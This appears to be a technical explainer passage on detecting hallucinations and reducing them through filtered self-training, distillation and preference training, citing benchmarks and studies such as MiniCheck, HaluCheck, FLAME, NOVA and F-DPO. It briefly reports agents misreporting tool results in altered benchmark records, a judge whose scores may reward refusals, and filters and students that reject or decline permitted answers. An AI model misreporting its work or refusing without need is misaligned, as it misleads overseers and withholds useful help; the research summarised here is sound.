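MiniCheck is a small model that checks whether a document supports a claim. Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so its developers used GPT-4 to construct training examples in two ways. In the first, they split a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, then combined all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence gave a second document that no longer supported the claim. In the second, GPT-4 summarised parts of human-written documents, and the developers removed one sentence at a time from the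 documents to see which facts in the summary lost their support. They fine-tuned a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset.

They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines several sets of claims with human labels. Models wrote most of the claims, and nobody inserted errors into them. The score is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims rejected}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

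so a verifier that accepts everything gets 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into atomic claims didn't clearly help. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. But splitting does show which part of a sentence is wrong, and a search engine may need the separate claims to find the right pages.

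MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, which is risky when a search returns many pages. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a false claim 20% of the time when it compares the claim with one page. With five pages, it would accept the claim 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time if its mistakes were independent. A developer who retrieves more evidence to avoid rejecting true claims may therefore accept more false ones.

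### How accurate are verifiers now?

The best published scores on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 were 79.51% for GauntletScore and 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, a single model. Hobbs and Hinson report both scores, and their company sells GauntletScore. The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024. On the original ten, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, only about three points more than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier.

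GauntletScore has two inexpensive models from different companies check each claim against its source, and adds a slower frontier model unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts a claim as contradicted only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone did about as well as the whole system (79.6% and 80.0%). One of the inexpensive models scored 78.7%, but it accepted claims more readily. It accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%.

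In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) found a similar contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap model that returns a decision without writing any text. Balanced accuracy on 495 claims was almost equal, at 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, but Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%. The published counts imply that Astra also rejected 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. A developer who mainly fears false statements would prefer Astra, and one who needs to keep as much good data as possible might prefer Jev.

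Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. At those prices, checking 200,000 claims against one passage each would cost about $1,800 with Astra or $10 with Jev. Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending Astra only the claims on which Jev was unsure. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand with no measurable loss of accuracy, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well.

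Claims that the benchmark labels "unsupported" can still be true. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), high scores on the benchmark mostly reflect finding and matching the relevant text. A specialised verifier with 7 billion parameters did little better than chance on mathematical claims.

Scores also depend heavily on the test data. The leading systems all score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the benchmark's datasets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports a score of 84.4 for o3-mini, a much older model, on a dataset also called ExpertQA. The difference in models is unlikely to explain this gap, so the two evaluations probably differ in their claims, labels or scoring.

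### Finding errors without a source

Some claims have no convenient source, or the developer has no budget for searching. One alternative is to ask the generator the same question many times. A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing tends to vary. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

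Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If nine of ten answers give 1982 as a computer's release year and one gives 1983, H is 0.33. If the answers split four, three and three among three different years, H is 1.09, and the developer should distrust all of them.

For longer texts, *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares individual facts across samples. It finds faulty sentences about as well as the leading sampling methods, and also shows which fact is in doubt. But no method that relies on comparing samples can find an error that the generator makes every time. If a generator has firmly learned that international students qualify for Medicare, it will repeat the claim in all ten answers.

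A probe is another option. It reads a model's activations at each token, written as a list of numbers **h**, and calculates

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b so that p is high for hallucinated tokens. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on long answers in which a Claude model with web search had labelled names, dates, citations and similar details.

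They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached 0.87, or 0.90 when they also trained parameters added to the model. A version of semantic entropy reached 0.71. The probe also takes far less compute, since it needs no extra samples.

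When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A person who independently labelled 50 details agreed with the system on 84% of them.

A developer often can't read the generator's activations, because many generators are available only through a company's interface. The developer can instead run the text through an open model, called an observer, and read that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model also detected hallucinations in text by others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses an observer to check whether a source supports a text. Its probe scored 0.894 on all the test data together but 0.859 when averaged over the tasks. Hallucination rates vary between tasks and generators, so part of the higher score came from distinguishing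 between tasks and generators. A probe works only with the observer it was trained on.

The third method is to ask another language model to judge the claims. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) concludes that language models are commonly the automatic evaluators that agree best with people. The judge should come from a different model family than the generator, since Do Rosario and Atef cite evidence that judges prefer their own writing. Without a source to check against, though, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

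### HaluCheck

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find false claims. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, contains almost 43,000 pairs of examples in English and Chinese. Each pair has a sound version and one with deliberate errors.

For the text examples, three large open models altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. They moved facts from one person or place to another, changed numbers and invented details. The instructions specified obvious, moderate or subtle changes. Another set describes people, places and events that don't exist.

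The remaining examples are records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers altered one step and adjusted the later steps to match. An agent might plan around an invented premise, pass the wrong city to a flight search, or misreport what a tool returned. Developers also train models on such records, so these errors matter for training data.

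Each altered example had to pass a quality check by all three models. People then inspected 100 examples from each subset. They judged about 98% of the alterations in the text valid, but only 92% of those in English agent records and 84% of those in Chinese ones.

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models without web search on an even mix of sound and altered examples. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model would score 50% either by guessing or by always answering "uncertain".

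| Model | English text | Locating the errors in it (F1) | English agent records | Chinese agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 25.3% | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

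F1 combines the share of errors a model located with the share of its reports that were correct. The low scores matter for filtering because a developer who wants to delete or correct a single claim needs to know which one is wrong. On agent records, even the best models missed many errors, although the evidence was in the record and they needed little outside knowledge.

Web search helped the five Qwen3 models that researchers tested with it, generally more than reasoning before answering did. Weak models gained the most but could still do worse than the best models did without search. The tests don't cover GPT-6 Astra, so the newest judges may do better.

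### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but they can be easier to find than the mistakes a generator makes by accident.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) shows an extreme case. Its simplest test pairs true statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets with false ones, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on these, compared with Obeso and colleagues' 0.87 on long answers. Almost any model can name the capital of France, so it can detect the substitution. Natural errors are more common on subjects where a model lacks information, and a judge or observer may have no more information than the generator did.

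HaluCheck's text is harder than that, but its altered passages often contain several errors, and noticing one is enough to flag the passage. One printed example of a "subtle" alteration, about a popular 1940s song, has six changes, including an invented citation of *Variety* magazine. On average, models flagged 82% of subtle examples and 77% of moderate ones, so the labels don't reliably indicate difficulty.

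A detector can also learn the habits of whoever inserted the errors. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck examples, and both improved on its test set. On test sets from other sources, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Other detectors trained on constructed errors face the same risk. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates training examples by applying a fixed list of error types to sound claims. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks a strong model for a true and a false answer to each question, then trains a detector on the difference in activations. *PARALLAX* (2026) marks one method's result as an artefact because activations supposedly recorded before the answer already contained information about its text.

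In other ways, inserted errors can be harder to find than those a model makes on its own. A designer can change 1941 to 1942 in an otherwise accurate passage, while a generator that knows little about a song may get the singer, year and label all wrong. MiniCheck's constructed examples are difficult by design, because support for a fact depends on a single missing sentence.

Qiu and colleagues found that the 14 models' accuracy on HaluCheck correlated with their accuracy on natural hallucinations at 0.95 for English text, 0.87 for Chinese text and only 0.17 for agent records. The text benchmark is therefore good for ranking judges, but a correlation can't show that a judge with 85% accuracy on inserted errors would also reach 85% on natural ones.

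### Why a judge can repeat the generator's mistakes

A judge from another model family has still learned from much of the same web text. If a misconception is common online, the generator may state it and the judge may accept it. Qiu and colleagues found that models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were also better at locating errors in Chinese text, with a correlation of 0.83. They suspect that both tasks depend on the model's memory of facts.

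A filter can be greatly weakened if the judge shares the generator's false beliefs. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the false claims it doesn't believe and none of those it does. If it believes 40% of the generator's false claims, it will catch only 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, of the total. A second judge with the same beliefs won't catch the claims that both believe, and their agreement may give the developer false confidence.

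Evidence from outside the models reduces this problem. When GauntletScore's two inexpensive models were both confident that the source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, though they agreed this confidently on only a fifth of the claims. Both models were given the source, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had answered from memory.

### What a filter does to a dataset

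Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses of 20 claims each, and 5% of the claims are false. That makes 10,000 false claims and 190,000 true ones. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones.

The filter flags 8,000 false claims and 9,500 true ones, so only 46% of the flagged claims are false. Removing all 17,500 leaves 182,500 claims, of which 2,000, or 1.1%, are false. This cuts the error rate by more than three-quarters but also removes one in 20 of the true claims.

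Discarding every response with a flag is much more wasteful. The chance that a given claim escapes a flag is 182,500/200,000, or 91.25%. If claims are independent, the chance that all 20 escape is

$$0.9125^{20} \approx 0.16$$

The detector keeps only about 1,600 of the 10,000 responses, and a fifth of those still contain at least one false claim. It also discards nearly two-thirds of the 3,585 responses that had no errors.

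About 34% of the dataset would remain if all the false claims were instead concentrated in 500 responses, but only 7.5% would remain if every response contained exactly one.

Real detectors often flag more true claims than this. The table applies measured rates to the same dataset, treating unsupported claims as false.

| Detector | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct | False claims among those left | Responses with no flag |
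|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% | 16% |
| Obeso and colleagues' labelling system | 80.6% | 15.8% | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 19% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Hobbs and Hinson's frontier model alone | 79.5% | 20.3% | 17% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| One of their inexpensive models | 67.8% | 10.5% | 25% | 1.9% | 6% |

These rates come from different tests, so the table can't rank the detectors for a particular dataset. It does show that most flags would be false alarms when errors are rare. The share of errors varies widely between generators. In the test data of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), hallucinated passages make up about 6% of the tokens from a Mistral model and 59% of those from the much smaller TinyLlama. The same detector's flags would be correct far more often on TinyLlama's text.

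A developer can reduce false alarms by removing a claim only if two detectors flag it. With two independent detectors like the one in the example, 93% of the removed claims would be false, and about half of the responses would have nothing removed. But 1.9% of the remaining claims would be false, up from 1.1% with one detector. The rule would help less if the detectors made the same mistakes.

Because of false alarms, a model that has to correct every flagged claim in this example will rewrite more true claims than false ones. It should see the evidence and be allowed to leave a claim unchanged.

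### What else the filter removes

Discarding whole responses favours short answers. With the example's detector, 63% of responses with five claims would remain, but fewer than 3% of those with 40. A student model trained on the remaining responses might learn to answer briefly even when a question needs detail.

Detectors also wrongly flag more true claims about rare topics, because fewer pages support those claims and judges have less information about them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of true claims about famous people and 15% of those about obscure ones. A fully accurate response of 20 claims would then pass with no flags 54% of the time for a famous person and 4% for an obscure one. Over repeated rounds of training, such a filter could remove rare subjects from the data even faster than random sampling does.

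Some filters also penalise exact figures or unusual wording. One rule in GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the test data, it rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. The system also kept 71% of the supported claims in a set based on Wikipedia citations, compared with 88% for one of its inexpensive models. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of the errors, and the agents attributed most of the system's own mistakes on this set to excessive strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase.

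A developer can look for these effects by comparing the length, subjects and number of specific details in the data before and after filtering. If one kind of response has mostly disappeared, having people check some of the rejected examples may be better than loosening the filter for everything.

### Estimating what remains

To estimate how many errors the detector missed, people have to check a random sample of the claims it accepted, without seeing its verdicts.

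Checking a few hundred claims is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If the checkers find four false claims among 400, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If they find none among 300, the rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit is then roughly three divided by the sample size. Claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so one claim from each of 400 responses gives a better estimate than 20 claims from each of 20. Long answers and rare topics may need separate samples because an overall average could hide a high error rate in them.

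The checkers' own mistakes matter when the error rate is low. Suppose 1.1% of the remaining claims are false, and the checkers recognise 90% of those but wrongly reject 2% of true claims. They will report an error rate of about 3%, and most of the errors they report won't be errors. If the developer knows both of the checkers' rates, the true rate is

$$e = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

where m is the reported rate, r is the share of false claims that the checkers recognise and f is the share of true claims that they wrongly reject. A cheaper safeguard is to have a second person look again at each claim that the first one rejected. In a sample of 400, that would mean about 12 claims.

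## Should a model be trained on its own answers instead of better ones?

In several experiments, student models trained on their own answers made fewer false claims than students trained on better answers. A developer who wants an accurate student would normally train it on the most accurate answers available, perhaps from a stronger model or one that can look things up. Researchers call training a model on its own answers self-training, and training it on a stronger model's answers distillation. Neither is the same as Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalty.

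### Better biographies, worse students

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, began with a single task, writing biographies. They showed the pre-trained Llama 2 7B a few examples and had it write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on each set, then trained each copy further with DPO, using a different kind of preference pair for each. None of the fine-tuned models could retrieve documents at test time.

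| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| The same model with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own text | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the retrieval-based text | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Own text, then DPO on its own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
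| Retrieval-based text, then DPO preferring that text to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the generator's text much more accurate, but training on that text produced the less accurate student. Lin and colleagues argue that the retrieved documents contained facts Llama 2 had never learned, so the student learned to write as if it had looked things up.

The fine-tuning result alone is weak evidence for this. The gap between the two students is only 2.2 points on 183 people, and training the model on its own text didn't improve it either.

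The 18-point gap after DPO is much harder to dismiss, but the two runs differ in more than the source of the text. In the first, Llama 2 wrote both biographies in each pair without retrieval, and the more accurate one was preferred. In the second, only the preferred biography in each pair came from the retrieval system, so the student could also learn any difference in style or detail between the two. It seems to have done so, because its biographies grew from about 37 claims to 48, and all the extra claims were false. Ranking pairs of retrieval-based biographies by accuracy would have shown how much of the damage came from unfamiliar facts.

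### Different answers for different instructions

A biography needs to be accurate, but a bedtime story doesn't. To extend the method to general instructions, Lin and colleagues first had to separate the two. They worked with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, each with a human-written answer:

1. A model fine-tuned on the human answers decides whether each instruction calls for facts. A question about the Commodore 64 does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.
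2. For each factual instruction, the pre-trained model writes ten answers of its own, after seeing five similar instructions with their human answers. The other instructions keep their human answers. The researchers fine-tune the pre-trained model on this mixture.
3. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of a further set of instructions and scores them from 1 to 5 on how well they follow the instruction. The scores supply ordinary preference pairs.
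4. For factual instructions, a second scorer splits each answer into claims and checks them against retrieved evidence. The most and least accurate answers form an extra pair, unless their scores for following the instruction differ by more than 0.5. DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair.

The discard rule in the last step keeps the student from learning that a useless answer is good because it contains no mistakes.

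Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness on 805 instructions by having a GPT-4 model compare each answer with one from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. The other columns are for biographies.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Win rate | Factual precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, with example biographies | Not tested | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
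| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 50% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, DPO on accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME fine-tuning and DPO | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant | 66.2% | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, the full method removed 6.5 false claims from the average biography and added 1.3 correct ones, with no loss of helpfulness. This is a better result than just reducing the number of claims. But the full method didn't make Llama 2 more precise than it was before alignment. The final model generated about 70% more correct claims than the pre-trained one and more than twice as many false ones.

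Much of the damage from ordinary DPO seems to come from longer answers. Ordinary DPO made answers to the 805 instructions about 64% longer, because the scorer gave higher scores to detailed answers. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, an actress the model probably had little information about, the ordinary version wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME version wrote a shorter one.

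Sorting the instructions helped a little. When Lin and colleagues used human answers and the model's own answers equally for every instruction, the fine-tuned model's precision fell from 49.5% to 48.4%, and its win rate against ordinary fine-tuning fell from 51.2% to 47.6%. The drop in win rate could be chance, since a win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly two points. Sorting individual sentences lowered precision. When they checked only the sentences that the model classed as factual, precision after DPO fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the model classed many sentences wrongly.

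### Choosing claims by evidence or by belief

FLAME's fine-tuning stage trains the student on its own answers without removing false claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests whether removing these errors first helps, and whether the student's own beliefs can be used to identify them.

The researchers had three models with about 7 billion parameters write ten texts about each of thousands of people, plots and medical terms. They split the texts into atomic claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, the small verifier, found support for it in the Wikipedia text on the subject. The internal filter kept a claim if a probe on the student's activations predicted that it was true. Another model merged the surviving claims into a paragraph. If none survived, the researchers trained the student to say that it didn't know. For comparison,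 they put human-written Wikipedia text, which they call gold text, through the same process, but without the external filter because they assumed the text was all correct.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on biographies of people who weren't in the training data. The last column is a rough calculation from the other three.

| Training text | Filter | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Abstentions | Supported claims per question |
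|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 |
| Gold | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 |
| Gold | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 |
| Own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 |
| Own | Evidence | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 |
| Own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 |

The gain in precision is large, but the model also gives much less supported information. The best student makes fewer than two unsupported claims per question, down from about 44, but it also makes fewer than six supported ones, down from more than 18. It declines to answer 29% of the time. This tradeoff might suit a developer whose users act on every sentence, but it would disappoint someone who wanted a full account of a person's life and was willing to check it.

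The last column also shows that the student trained with the probe and the one trained with outside evidence give about the same number of supported claims, but the probe-trained student gives fewer unsupported ones. Across the three models and three subjects, the probe's lead over outside evidence ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points.

Gold text didn't always help. It lowered Llama 2's precision on plots from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%. On medical terms, it helped Mistral and Llama 2 a lot but barely affected Gemma.

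### What the length control rules out

The probe rejected more claims than the external filter did, which left shorter texts to train on. Short answers are easier to get right than long ones, so the student trained with the probe could have scored higher just because it had learned from shorter texts. To correct for this, the researchers counted the claims that survived in each of the four main versions of a training example and cut every version to the smallest count.

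This rules out the number of claims in the training data as the reason for the differences between those four students, but not differences in how hard the claims are. When the two filters disagreed, the probe tended to keep vaguer claims. For example, only the probe accepted that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer "published books", and only the external filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. A student that learns to make vague claims will have higher factual precision without gaining any knowledge.

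The way the researchers shortened the texts may also have favoured the student's own text. They kept the claims with the highest scores from the probe or MiniCheck, but kept the first claims from the unfiltered gold text.

The control also doesn't apply to the comparison with the original model, whose answers were six times as long. The random filter helps show how much of the gain comes from length. It keeps the same number of claims as the other versions, regardless of whether they are true, and it raised Mistral's precision from 29.6% to 53.4%. That is about half of the total gain and nearly equals the result for gold text. But the students trained this way also declined to answer 28.5% of the time, presumably because they saw the same refusals, so length alone may not explain even this half.

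Repetition may also explain why gold text did poorly. There was one gold text per subject and ten of the student's own, so the researchers trained on gold text for ten times as many steps. Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the harm from unfamiliar facts comes in later passes through the data, so fewer passes might have narrowed the gap.

### Selecting familiar answers from a stronger model

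Filtering gold text with the probe raised Mistral's precision on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%, even though the claims still came from Wikipedia. Whether a claim is already familiar to the student may therefore matter more than who wrote it. If so, a developer could use a stronger generator and keep only the answers familiar to the student.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, developed a method of this kind called NOVA. The student first answers each instruction several times. If it knows the subject, its answers should have similar internal representations, and many of them should mean the same as the stronger model's answer. NOVA scores the familiarity of an example as

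$$F = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}$$

where F_ins measures how widely the representations of the student's answers spread. To calculate F_res, a separate model groups the student's answers by meaning and finds the group that best matches the stronger model's answer. F_res is the share of all the student's answers in that group. Suppose the stronger model gives 1982 as the Commodore 64's release year. If eight of the student's ten answers also do, F_res is 0.8.

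NOVA then ranks the examples by familiarity and by quality, which it scores with a reward model trained on expert preferences, and averages the two ranks. Si and colleagues applied NOVA to Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the top 5%. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests how well a model handles conversations and instructions.

| Training examples | Factual precision on biographies | MT-Bench |
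|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity alone produced the most accurate student, but it was a much worse assistant. With the combined ranking, precision was five points lower, but the student recovered almost all of the lost ability. The combined ranking also raised Llama 3 70B's precision from 53.7% to 60.9%, so the benefit wasn't limited to a small student.

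The 8B model became more accurate without saying less, unlike the students in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. It answered every question and gave 33.8 facts per biography, compared with 32.0 after training on the whole dataset.

Some of the gain may come from using less data. Three rival methods that select examples mainly for quality or usefulness reached about 47% precision with 5% of the dataset, an improvement more than half as large as NOVA's.

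NOVA also accepts or rejects whole responses, so it can't remove one unfamiliar claim and keep the rest. And it will probably keep any misconception that GPT-4 and the student share.

### When the answer is in the prompt

The case for self-training is weaker if the student will have a source to read when it answers. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White et al., 2025) compared self-training with distillation for a customer-service system that answers questions about a Samsung television using passages from its manual. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416 questions with answers from the same 208 sections of the manual, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on each set.

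Three people graded 100 answers from each model. By majority vote, they found hallucinations in seven answers from the self-trained model and nine from the distilled one, compared with 13 from Llama 3 before fine-tuning and nine from GPT-4o itself. On a larger set of human-written questions, 88.8% of the self-trained model's claims were supported, compared with 89.6% of the distilled model's. Neither comparison shows a clear difference between self-training and distillation.

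However, GPT-4o had corrected both datasets, so the self-trained model also learned from a stronger model's judgement. In an earlier experiment on the manual, Lewis and colleagues compared ways of cleaning Llama 3's answers before training on them. The trained models scored 88.0% with no cleaning, 89.7% when GPT-4o cleaned the answers and 82.0% when the larger Llama 3 70B did. The test had only 50 questions, so small gaps mean little, but training on badly cleaned answers may be worse than training on uncleaned ones.

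Familiarity still seemed to matter, even with the manual in the prompt. The researchers used the original Llama 3 to measure the perplexity of each question and answer, which is higher for less expected text. They then built one mixture of relatively familiar examples and one of relatively unfamiliar examples, each with half its examples from GPT-4o and half from Llama 3. The student trained on the familiar mixture scored 91.0%, and the one trained on the unfamiliar mixture scored 88.3%. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model writes more reliably if its training text resembles what it would have written, because at test time it has to continue from its own words.

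Adding 100 examples with the wrong passage improved the overall quality of the answers most. For these, Llama 3 wrote a reply that mentioned the user's question and explained that the passage didn't contain the answer. The number of good answers, including appropriate refusals, rose from 82 to 91 out of 100. Training a student model to recognize when a passage lacks the answer may therefore help more than choosing the best generator.

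### Pairs that differ only in their facts

Preference training is another way to use text that the student didn't write. In FLAME's pilot, the retrieval-based biographies differed from the rejected ones in many ways. A developer can avoid this by making the rejected answer from a correct one, changing only a few of its facts.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, included such pairs in a method called F-DPO. They started with about 80,000 existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or hallucinated. If a pair preferred a hallucinated response to a factual one, they swapped the two. To get more pairs with a clear difference, they had a model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. These corrupted answers could serve as the rejected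 responses. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 paired a factual response with a hallucinated one.

This deliberately puts false statements into the training data. DPO trains the student away from the corrupted response, but supervised fine-tuning would train it to reproduce that response, so a developer has to keep the corrupted responses out of any later supervised fine-tuning set.

F-DPO also changes the DPO loss. With s(y) as the shift between the student and the reference model, as before, the loss for each pair is

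$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)$$

where Δh is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if both responses have the same label. Ordinary DPO gives less weight to pairs that the student already ranks correctly, and the term λ delays this for pairs that differ in accuracy. Suppose β is 0.1 and the student already favours the right answer by a shift of 30. An ordinary pair then has about 5% of its maximum weight. With λ at 100, the value that the researchers recommend, a pair that differs in accuracy still has 99.9%.

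On questions from the same source as the training data, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored as hallucinated fell from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3 8B and from 7.2% to 0.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models tested. For the 14B model, swapping the mislabelled pairs under ordinary DPO gave a rate of 3.6%, and using λ without swapping gave 3.2%, so both parts contributed.

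The results on AlpacaEval, a separate set of instructions, are much less impressive. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 to 24 of 805 answers. Most other models' rates changed by about one percentage point or less.

The size of the first improvement probably reflects how the judge scored factuality. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the students, so a student could score higher by learning its preferences. Its factuality scores also mixed accuracy with safety. In one printed example, it gave a playful "sneaky" guide to divorce without lawyers 1 out of 10 for factuality because the guide encouraged unlawful behaviour, while a refusal of another harmful request scored 9. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample, with a correlation of 0.8, but some of the fall in "hallucinations" may come from more refusals.

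F-DPO doesn't test whether the student has already learned the facts in the preferred answer. If the student has learned them, comparing that answer with the corrupted version trains it to choose the truth over a plausible alternative, but otherwise the pair may teach it another exact claim that it can't support.

### Does self-training entrench mistakes?

An obvious objection to self-training is that a student can't learn anything new from itself and will become more certain of its errors. Whether it becomes more certain depends on the filter. Suppose a student gives the true answer to a question with probability p and otherwise gives a false one. A filter keeps a share a of the true answers and a share b of the false ones. After training on what remains, the loss is lowest when the student gives the true answer with probability

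$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

Take a student that correctly denies that international students qualify for Medicare in Australia only 30% of the time.

| Filter | True answers kept | False answers kept | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Checks official pages | 90% | 20% | 66% | 90% |
| Shares the student's belief | 30% | 90% | 12.5% | 4.5% |

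These filter rates are illustrative. Without a filter, training on the answers moves the student neither towards nor away from the truth about Medicare. This fits Lin and colleagues' pilot, where fine-tuning on unfiltered biographies lowered precision only slightly, from 39.1% to 37.9%. A filter that uses outside evidence moves the student towards the truth, while one that shares the student's misconception entrenches it, as the objection predicts.

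The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* falls between the last two filters. It reads the student's internal state, but the researchers trained it on labels from MiniCheck and Wikipedia, so it contains some outside evidence. Still, Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims the probe kept for Mistral's biographies and 63.5% of those it kept for Gemma's plots. Both students nevertheless became more precise than those trained on externally checked claims.

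So training on errors the student already believes seems to do less harm on average than training on true claims it doesn't believe. But particular misconceptions could still get worse even if the average improves. To check for this, researchers would need to follow individual false beliefs through training and see whether the student repeats them more often or more confidently. Until then, a developer who trains a medical assistant on its own answers should check even its most confident claims against outside sources.

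The other half of the objection is largely correct. A filter can only choose from what the student writes. If the student gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, ten samples have about a 1% chance of including it. Self-training can help the student recall facts it now recalls only sometimes, but it can't supply a fact that the student never learned.

Training a student to decline whenever it lacks knowledge could also make it less useful for some groups of people. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that models may know less about people of certain genders or races. The student would then decline more often when asked about them.

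### When a stronger generator is the better choice

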